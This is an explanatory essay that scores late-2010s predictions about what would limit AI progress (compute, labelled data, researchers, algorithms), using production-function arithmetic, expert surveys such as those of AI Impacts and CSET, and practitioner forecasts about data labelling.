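# Predictions of the late 2010s about what would limit AI progress, and how they turned out

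## What a bottleneck is and how a prediction about one can be scored

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers, companies, government advisers and professional forecasters made many predictions about what would hold back progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some expected a shortage of data, trained experts or new ideas, and others expected computing bills that nobody could pay. The predictions often conflicted, and people used them to argue about decisions such as which datasets a government should open and how many specialists it should train. As of December 2026, enough has happened to check many of them.

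An input is anything that goes into AI progress: data, researchers' work, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and money. The standard list at the time was shorter. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarized it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." That list leaves out researchers' work and money, both of which figured heavily in the predictions.

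Nearly all of the argument was about neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is the network's training compute.

### What a reader of the time had seen

The story usually starts with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which described a network trained on 1.3 million images, labelled by people, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network, soon known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 18.9% of the time, considerably less often than those of earlier systems. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016)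 later described AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that was trained to play the board game Go on games between human experts and games against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, which had seemed at least a decade off.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel, whereas earlier designs mostly processed them one by one. The paper's larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips and translated English to French slightly better than a system that had taken about fifty times as many operations to train. OpenAI then scaled up the design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its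 prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put GPT-3 at over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, which mostly lacked that ability.

People with different theories of what limited AI progress could find support in the same advances. AlexNet depended on both a large labelled dataset and a network that was large for its time. The transformer was a new idea, but much of its value came from letting developers make fuller use of parallel hardware. GPT-3 seemed to show the importance of compute, but it was also trained on hundreds of gigabytes of text.

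### Four claims in nearly the same words

"Compute is what matters in AI" can mean at least four things, and writers of the period moved between them without much warning.

It can mean that compute was a *driver*, an input whose past growth explains much of past progress, as in "faster chips account for most of the improvement in image recognition since 2012". *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cited a finding by the researcher Katja Grace that, in several fields, better algorithms contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware did. On those figures both were drivers, but this doesn't show which of them the field was short of in 2015.

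Saying that compute limits AI progress can mean that compute is the *bottleneck*, or binding constraint. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time, while increases in the others would do little. An example is the claim "In 2020, extra compute would speed up deep learning far more than extra researchers." This claim compares the effect of adding a little more of each input at a stated time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) came close to this claim when it said that it would not be historically unusual for deep learning to become limited by compute, since Frank Rosenblatt's first neural networks had been too.

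Or the claim may be about *advantage*, as in "the country with the most computing power will lead in AI". CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a 2020 article, treated the contest between the United States and China as one over data, algorithms and computing power. For a claim of this sort to hold, the input must be a bottleneck, and the rival must have less of it and be unable to buy it, copy it or manage without it. Having more of an input gives a country no advantage if its rival already has enough.

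Last, a *local constraint* is a shortage that affects one team, firm or country but may not slow the field as a whole. For example, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called data scarcity a common barrier for researchers at universities and startups (CNAS 2019). That could be true even while a handful of large companies had all the data they could use and kept advancing the frontier (the most capable models, and the few developers that build them).

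The easiest mistake is to treat a local constraint as a bottleneck, because people report the shortages they face, and far more people work outside the frontier developers than inside them.

### When a shortage becomes a bottleneck

Being short of an input does not by itself make that input a bottleneck. Everything depends on *substitution*, which means making up for a scarce input with more of another. AlphaGo's games against itself were a substitution of compute for human game records. GPT-3 was another. As Brown and colleagues explained, the usual method needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and GPT-3 typically got by on 10 to 100 in its prompt, at the price of a far larger training run. (It still did poorly on some reading-comprehension and inference tests.)

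Economists describe substitution with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. For compute C and research labour L it reads:

output = [γ·C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

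Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes if σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes a product of powers, the Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose a laboratory has one unit of compute and ten of labour, with equal weights. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L). Output is then 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. Doubling the labour raises it by about 5%, to 1/(0.5 + 0.025), or 1.90. Doubling the compute instead raises it by about 83%, to 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or 3.33. If σ is 1, output is the square root of C × L, and doubling either input adds 41%. If σ is 2, doubling the labour adds more than doubling the compute.

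| How well compute and labour substitute | Output at C = 1, L = 10 | Gain from doubling labour | Gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.82 | 5% | 83% |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.16 | 41% | 41% |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.33 | 73% | 21% |

The laboratory is equally short of compute in every row, but compute is a bottleneck only in the top row. The bottleneck there is severe, because even with unlimited labour, output would never pass 2.00, a tenth above where it started.

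Such a ceiling can still be very high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives a general result for research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and only humans can do the rest. With unlimited compute, the limit is L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is what the humans would manage alone. If σ is 0.5, the limit is four times L with half the tasks automated and a hundred times L with nine-tenths automated. A prediction that there is a bottleneck is therefore separate from a prediction that progress will be slow.

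The bottleneck can also change as inputs grow. If σ stays at 0.5 and the laboratory's compute grows from 1 to 10 while its labour stays at 10, doubling either input raises output by a third. If compute then grows to 100, labour becomes the bottleneck, and the earlier figures are reversed: doubling labour adds 83%, while doubling compute adds 5%. Training compute was growing very fast in these years, as OpenAI documented in 2018, so a statement about the bottleneck could be right when written and wrong three years later.

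All this would be more useful if σ were known. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted heavily towards it, so the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies easy substitution. But the largest models had grown so fast that an experiment at close to full size had become more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means no substitution at all. The data were so thin that they had to assume, for instance, that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year. Still, the two estimates belong at opposite ends of the table, and the choice between them depends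 on what a researcher needs compute for.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running models, compute for training, and data as possible bottlenecks on AI that improves AI. They too argue that whether any of these binds depends on how complementary the inputs are. They express the strength of each link between an input and an output as an elasticity, the percentage change in the output from a 1% change in that input with the others held fixed. This elasticity is a different quantity from σ, and in the top row of the table it is 0.91 for compute and 0.09 for labour. Hardly any predictions from the late 2010s included a value for either this elasticity or σ.

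### Brundage's case for a model

In 2015 Brundage, then at Arizona State University, observed that people arguing about an intelligence explosion or mass unemployment each relied on some theory of how AI progresses, but rarely specified it in enough detail to be tested. Brundage wanted explicit models. In support, Brundage cited findings from the forecasting literature that quantitative technology forecasts had generally done better than qualitative ones, and that predictions about AI based on a model had done better than those based on intuition.

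The proposed model would treat hardware as a separate variable. It would also include the scale and quality of human research effort, perhaps measured in quality-adjusted research years or funding. Brundage thought the supply of training data might also be critical for economic questions, since some tasks had much more of it than others. The model would also account for human tuning, because a program that reaches a given score after a specialist has adjusted it for weeks represents less progress than one that reaches the same score without tuning.

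Brundage's most useful passage describes how hardware and software interact, which shows why credit for progress is hard to divide between them. Faster hardware improves the performance of existing algorithms, for instance by making larger networks practical. New software lets developers spread a job over more machines. Either can make a system faster at the same level of performance. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, so they find better algorithms sooner. If this last effect is large, some of what gets counted as algorithmic progress is actually due to compute, and a split like Grace's understates compute's contribution.

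Brundage listed what a model should contain, including hardware, research effort, data and the links between them, but did not write down an equation or estimate any parameters. The list has held up well, since economists now put these things in their models. It is much less clear whether such a model would have produced better predictions in 2015, because a decade later the central parameter could still have been anywhere between zero and 2.6.

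### How earlier scorers worked

People have made mistakes when scoring old predictions. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts in September 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the field's reputation for hype was a reason to discount the forecasts being made at the time. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and then went back to the original sources.

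Old predictions about AI can look quite different in context. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, famously wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". His next sentences were about the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service, so it is unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI at all. In another often-cited case, *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article made basic errors, misspelling the name of the robot it was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

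Simon, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good all made other, genuine predictions that were far too optimistic, and Muehlhauser did not conclude that the early hype was a myth. But the most outspoken forecasters did not represent the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult-human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The best-known collection of dated forecasts was also unrepresentative. Of its 65 entries, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers had links to those same circles and may simply have used the forecasts that were easiest to find.

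Anyone collecting predictions about data or compute from the late 2010s risks finding mostly those that were extreme or turned out spectacularly right or wrong, because those are the ones people quote. Sometimes the only record of a forecast is in the announcement of the result that proved it wrong. The AlphaGo paper, for example, reports that beating a professional Go player had been thought at least a decade away, but its abstract does not say who thought so.

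Hindsight is harder to guard against. Muehlhauser found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, but admitted having no way to know how it would have read without knowledge of the next fifty years. As a partial remedy, Muehlhauser asked what a forecaster of the time could have found out. After under 15 hours of study, mostly talking to optimists, the forecaster might well have shared their optimism. After more than 40, they would probably have agreed with the sceptics, since Claude Shannon and John Pierce of Bell Labs had publicly explained why the problems looked hard. The same test suits a 2017 prediction about, say, labelled images. It is fair to ask what work on learning without labels was already in print, but not to expect the author to have foreseen GPT-3.

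Loosely worded forecasts are harder to score. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) examines Richard Albright's scoring of 100 technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and counted it as accurate if the average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate by this standard. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims, so on the most natural reading they were badly overconfident. The judges agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

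Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubted that much could be learned from old forecasts. Many were too vague. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear what would qualify. Few forecasters gave a probability. There was usually no baseline, such as a poll of well-informed people or a simple extrapolation, to distinguish hard forecasts from easy ones, and often nobody had planned to check the results. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, described a forecast that was easier to score, because chess ratings are numerical and matches have winners. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the world champion in 1997.

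### The scoring rules

Open Philanthropy asks its staff to write predictions in a fixed form: with X% confidence, I predict this, by time Y. Predictions about AI's inputs almost never take that form, so a scorer has to reconstruct the missing parts from the surrounding text. The scorer can do most of this by asking four questions.

- Who made the prediction? This means a named person or organisation, in the original text where it survives.
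- What did they predict, and for whom? A shortage at universities is a different event from a shortage at the frontier, and a claim about a driver is a different claim from one about a bottleneck.
- By when?
- What evidence would count against it? If the author gave none, the scorer has to say what a reasonable reader at the time would have accepted.

A prediction *held* if events matched it for the people and the period its author meant. It *failed* if they did not, even if the reasoning was sensible and an unexpected outside event was the cause. It *held for a narrower group or period* if, like many predictions, it was true of some people, or for a while, but not as widely as its author claimed. If CNAS had written that scarce data would slow AI as a whole, and universities had struggled while the largest companies advanced quickly, its prediction would have held for a narrower group. CNAS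 limited its actual claim to universities and startups, so the companies' progress would not count against it.

Everything else is *too vague to score*, including some careful writing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This is a fair statement of uncertainty, but no outcome could prove it wrong. Most statements that an input "could" or "may" run short are also too vague to score, unless the author says how likely a shortage is.

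A warning can turn out false because people acted on it. Brown and colleagues gave the need for labelled examples in every new task as a practical reason for wanting a model like GPT-3. Someone who had predicted that this need would keep limiting language models would be scored as wrong, though they might have been right about the shortage and wrong only in assuming that nobody would find a way round it. A verdict of *failed* should therefore come with the reason: the forecaster misjudged either how much of the input there would be or what could replace it.

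## What AI researchers told surveys about the causes of progress

Between 2012 and 2023 several teams surveyed AI researchers about which inputs drive progress. Such surveys are less likely than collections of old predictions to favour extreme views, because they put the same question to hundreds of researchers, most of whom nobody would otherwise have quoted. Researchers ranked computing at or near the top when asked about past progress, but they expected more from new ideas in the future.

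### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet, and 170 replied. The respondents included people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on "artificial general intelligence", members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the field's 100 most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.

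Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 47.9%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and "integrated cognitive architectures" (designs that combine several mental abilities in one system) followed, with 42.0% each. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Nearly a third of respondents chose methods that nobody yet knew of.

The systems that have since come closest to Müller and Bostrom's description combine the fourth, fifth and sixth choices, since they are neural networks trained on very large datasets with a great deal of hardware. The ranking is too vague to score, however, because a tick meant only that someone thought an approach might be among the main contributors, and the top six options were within about 12 percentage points of each other. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave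 dates, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They also found no relevant link between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. Respondents who ticked faster hardware, for example, did not expect such machines noticeably sooner or later than the rest.

### Imagining a decade with less

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked about the past in a more informative way. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They asked each respondent to imagine that there had been less of one input over the previous decade, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. The question had five versions, one for each input. Each respondent got three at random, and between 59 and 71 people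 answered each version. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022.

| What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| A 5-fold fall in hardware prices instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

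These medians can be converted into rough elasticities, which most predictions of the period lacked. Suppose progress is proportional to researcher effort raised to some power a. Halving the effort then leaves 2^(−a) of the progress. The median respondent in 2016 thought 70% would be left, so a is about 0.51. This means 1% more research effort would have produced roughly half a percent more progress. The same calculation gives 0.74 for both datasets and funding.

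The answers about researchers and algorithms also fit together plausibly. If half the algorithmic progress would have meant half the overall progress, and if researchers contributed only by improving algorithms, then half as many researchers would still have found about 70% of the improvements. This result makes sense if research teams often duplicate each other's work or would have reached each other's ideas a little later.

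The hardware answer is harder to interpret. AI Impacts chose a 5-fold fall in price because it is about half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. If progress is linear in the logarithm of price, a 5-fold fall would produce log 5 / log 20, or 54%, of the progress, a loss of 46%. The 2016 median of 50% is close to this, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that each halving of the price of computing produced the same amount of progress.

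Whether this makes hardware more important than researchers depends on how one measures the shortfall in computing. By the end of the imagined decade, a dollar would have bought a quarter as much computing as it really did. Losing half the progress to a fourfold shortfall implies an exponent of 0.5, almost the same as for researcher effort. But the shortfall would have grown gradually, and its average over the ten years is roughly twofold, which implies an exponent of 1, about twice the figure for researcher effort.

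The wording may also have raised the estimates for hardware, because people's estimates tend to drift towards numbers they have just read. Grace and colleagues gave examples of the kind of number they wanted. These were 75% and 20% in the hardware version, 50% and 20% in the researcher version, and only 20% in the other three.

However, the question covered only part of what computing contributed. A 20-fold fall in price over ten years means the price halved about every 28 months. The amount of computing used in the largest training runs grew much faster than that, because developers were also spending more on them. Respondents who attributed much of the progress to this extra spending could express this only in the funding version of the question, which also included salaries and a laboratory's other expenses.

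The losses for hardware and algorithms also add up to too much if progress is simply a sum of separate contributions. Halving hardware's contribution would then lose half of its share of progress, so a 50% loss would mean that hardware accounted for all progress. The same is true of algorithms. Together the two losses should come to no more than 50%, but the 2016 medians come to 100%. The medians are consistent with two explanations. Respondents may have thought of the inputs as multiplying each other, as when a new training method works only on hardware fast enough to run it, or they may have overestimated the importance of whatever they were asked about.

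The survey answers do count against the idea that a single input held back all progress during the decade. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a severe compute bottleneck, halving the compute would cut output by 48%, while halving the labour would cut it by only 8%. All five medians are well above 8%, so researchers in 2016 apparently thought that a shortage of any of these inputs would have slowed progress.

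### Witbrock's split

Few people at the time directly estimated what share of AI progress came from each cause. Michael Witbrock, a manager at IBM Research, did so for a July 2017 article by Anthes in *Communications of the ACM*. He estimated that about two-thirds of the advances of the previous ten years had come from more processing power, much of it from graphics chips, with about 20% from bigger datasets and 10% from better algorithms. Service-science.info's *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms* opens with this passage.

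A split like this treats progress as a sum, so halving hardware's contribution would have reduced progress by about a third, and halving that of algorithms by about 5%. The median researcher a year earlier had estimated 50% for each. The two estimates differ most on algorithms, by a factor of ten. Witbrock's passage gives no method or measure of progress, and it doesn't address Brundage's point that credit is hard to divide between hardware and algorithms.

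Witbrock added that advances in the basic learning algorithms had become the main driver of progress. The claim is too vague to score because it gives no measure or period. The transformer, which appeared the same year, seems to support it well, but much of GPT-3's advance three years later came from sheer size. The claim still matters because researchers made much the same forecast in 2022.

### The later rounds

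AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 researchers and got 738 responses, some of them partial, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. The median losses for hardware and datasets had each risen by ten points, and those for researchers and funding had each fallen by five. One would expect shifts in that direction after larger models trained on more text had done so well. The hardware figure, 60%, was also well above the 46% expected if every halving of price had produced equal progress, which suggests that respondents may now have thought the more recent price falls had mattered most.

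These changes deserve little weight. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a few respondents can move a median by five or ten points, and the 2016 groups were small. AI Impacts had also changed the wording of the hardware version slightly, from "the last 10 years" to "the last n years".

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a third and much larger round from October 2023. It had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, though the response rate was still only 15%. The paper charts the answers about inputs but doesn't list the medians. Respondents again thought that slower falls in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most. Algorithms, which had tied with hardware for first place in 2016, now ranked last, along with researcher effort.

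Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even answers cut against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. That reading is reasonable, but the answers are weak evidence against the importance of compute as a whole, because the question left out the growth in spending on it. They also advised caution about all the answers, because far more people than they expected had answered 0% (no difference) or 100% (all progress lost), which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. Someone who thought it was about how much progress would *remain*, for instance, would write 100 to mean that nothing would change. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which moved the question to an appendix and repeated the warning there, but not the remark about cheap computing.

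The same survey provides evidence that wording can greatly affect answers. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues used only one wording for the questions about inputs, so nobody knows how much a different one would have changed those answers.

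AI Impacts has since run another survey. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, in a reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 answers about inputs to AI progress still appear to be the latest published.

### What held up researchers' own projects

AI Impacts had asked about the whole field. In 2022 a team at CSET asked American researchers about their own work, partly because of a proposal to spend $2.25 billion on a national AI research resource. Supporters of the proposal assumed that access to compute was holding researchers back, and the CSET team could find no study that had asked researchers directly. (A 2018 conference survey had asked how much unlimited compute would speed up progress, but had no matching question about data or talent.)

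The survey in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) started from a list of about 31,000 email addresses, mostly of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked at universities.

Ninety percent of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said this of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. The wording exaggerates the gap, because almost any research project needs skilled people, but many good ones need neither *large* amounts of compute nor *unique* data.

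Researchers were also asked what they would do first if the budget for their current project doubled. This was a better test of what they were short of, though only for that project. About half said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The answers are harder to interpret because people faced different prices for compute. Among academics, 82% used computers at their own institution, and some of them may have paid nothing for it, so they would have had less reason to spend a bigger budget on compute than a company that rents by the hour.

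Respondents had also turned down or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, more people chose compute than data or technical staff, although grants were the most popular choice.

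### Why the typical researcher is a poor guide to the frontier

Respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. They were also more likely to have changed their plans because they lacked it, and to see it as a driver of progress. Gelles and colleagues concluded that compute constrained progress towards more general models, but that this affected only a small minority of AI researchers; talent was the greater constraint for most.

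This is partly because researchers choose problems they have the means to work on. One respondent would have loved more compute but chose projects that did not need it, adding that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". Someone who has made this choice can truthfully report that compute rarely limits their work, and would not count among their rejected projects the ones they never considered because computing cost too much.

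A survey also gives a doctoral student with two graphics cards the same weight as the person planning the world's largest training run, who may have far more effect on what the best models can do. The sample included only 120 industry researchers and too few people in some of the most relevant groups, such as language modellers and the staff of AI startups, for Gelles and colleagues to draw strong conclusions about them.

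Surveys like this one are therefore good evidence of local constraints, and an agency deciding whether to offer universities computers or salaries should take the CSET results seriously. But such surveys are poor evidence of what limits the frontier. The AI Impacts questions avoid this problem in principle because they concern AI as a whole, but most respondents had never run a frontier laboratory either and had to guess.

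### The forecast for 2022 to 2032

In the CSET survey, Gelles and colleagues also asked how strongly people agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and that each would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed it drove the past decade | Strongly agreed it would drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
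| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Compute fell from first place to fourth, and algorithms rose from last to first. These were the only statistically significant changes. The respondents shared the view Witbrock had expressed five years earlier, that hardware had driven most of the progress so far but ideas were becoming the main driver. Gelles and colleagues cited a similar view from the head of OpenAI, who said in a 2023 *Wired* article that the age of giant models was already over.

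As of December 2026, the forecast is about four and a half years old, slightly less than half the period it covers. Its prediction about algorithms is holding up so far. The best-known new method since the survey, using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before they answer, has been a major source of progress. The respondents had probably also underestimated how much algorithms had contributed in the past. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, faster than hardware was improving.

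The prediction that compute would matter less is proving wrong so far, at least at the frontier. Training and running reasoning models both take a great deal of compute, so the new idea raised the demand for hardware. The four developers that Whitfill and Wu studied also shifted heavily towards compute over the decade to 2024, which would be surprising if it were becoming less important. This verdict is provisional, since the predicted decade runs until 2032. It also applies only to the comparison between the two decades. Respondents rated each factor separately, and 40% still strongly agreed that compute would be a driver.

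Gelles and colleagues did not report why people expected compute to matter less. Some may have thought that larger training runs would soon become unaffordable, as *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* had warned two years earlier. If so, they underestimated how much compute developers would buy. Others may have expected better algorithms to replace compute, but developers used the two together. A simpler explanation could be that the survey went to people who mostly work on algorithms, and they probably expected their own work to produce results.

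## The prediction that labelled data would run short

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had rated datasets as one of several inputs that mattered to past progress. People who advised businesses went further, predicting that the slow work of labelling data would determine how quickly AI spread. Most commercial AI at the time depended on labelled data, meaning examples that people had marked with the correct answer, and each new task seemed to need thousands or millions of them.

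### What practitioners told businesses

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who then led about 1,200 AI staff at the Chinese search company Baidu, told executives that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software is trained on many inputs paired with the right responses until it can produce the responses itself. Ng called the amount of data this required its "Achilles' heel". A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recognizer needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

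The consulting firm McKinsey gave similar advice in 2018. McKinsey Quarterly's *What AI can and can't do (yet) for your business* listed five limits on AI, with data labelling first and the difficulty of obtaining large datasets second. The other three were explaining a model's decisions, carrying its learning over to new tasks, and bias. Even a minor change in the task could mean collecting another large dataset. For instance, a self-driving vehicle at a mine would need data for every kind of weather it might operate in. McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* cited a rule of thumb of about 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable results, and at least 10 million examples to match or beat human performance.

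At ten seconds each, ten million labels would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 people working for a year. A large company could easily afford that for one valuable product, but not for every small task in the business, especially where the labeller had to be a radiologist. The predicted shortage was therefore always more plausible as a limit on how widely AI would spread than on what the best-funded developers could build.

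Jeff Dean, the head of the Google Brain research group, told a conference that it would be hard to make deep learning work with 10 examples and that 100,000 was the scale at which to start considering it, VentureBeat reported. But practitioners already knew of an exception, called transfer learning. Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, pointed out that ten or twenty images could be enough to teach a new category to a network that had already learned many others. This worked best when the new images resembled the old ones, so a network trained on everyday photographs would probably do worse on X-rays.

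McKinsey also listed possible solutions, including transfer learning, "one-shot" learning from a single example, and networks that generate artificial training images, but warned that these solutions and their widespread commercial use could be years away.

### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

Alexander Wissner-Gross applied the claim to the whole field in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors for the most interesting recent scientific news. He suggested that datasets, more than algorithms, might be the key limit on the development of human-level AI. As evidence, he gave the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances. Quanto (2016) repeated the argument for data scientists in a post with the same title.

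| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
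| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

If an advance comes soon after a dataset but long after an algorithm, the lack of that dataset plausibly delayed it. Wissner-Gross concluded that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

The comparison is lopsided, though. In five of the six cases the system used a later variant of the algorithm, but Wissner-Gross counted from the original publication. Yet he dated Watson's documents from an update the year before. The table also leaves out hardware, which was improving throughout. Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess, and the Atari "dataset" was a collection of games that the program could play as often as its computers allowed. The table also includes only successes, so we can't tell from it how many good datasets led to nothing.

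GPT-3 fits the pattern poorly. Its design, the transformer, was three years old, and its newest web text was about a year old.

Wissner-Gross also made the more specific forecast that, given the right datasets of writing and exams, the algorithms and hardware of the day might be enough for machines to write long creative works at a human level or pass standardized exams within a few years. Language models can now do much of this, but they needed a new design and far more hardware, and they learned mostly from general web pages. The word "might" makes the forecast too vague to score, but without it the forecast would have failed.

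### An experiment with 300 million images

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of training on more data. Over the previous five years, networks had grown larger and graphics chips more powerful, but most vision researchers were still training on the same million or so labelled images from ImageNet. Google had an internal collection of 300 million images, with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had produced the labels from web pages, the links between them and feedback from users. About 20% of the labels were wrong, and the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

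Sun and colleagues trained a standard 101-layer network on this collection, which took two months on 50 graphics chips. They then trained it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks and compared it with a network first trained on ImageNet. The scores below are out of 100, and each row uses a different measure.

| Task | Started from ImageNet | Started from 300 million images | Started from both |
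|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (COCO) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

They also trained networks on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Each tenfold increase in images added about the same number of points to the networks' scores for finding and outlining objects, with no sign of a plateau. But each further gain of that size would require ten times as many images as the last, and paying people to label them would eventually become unaffordable.

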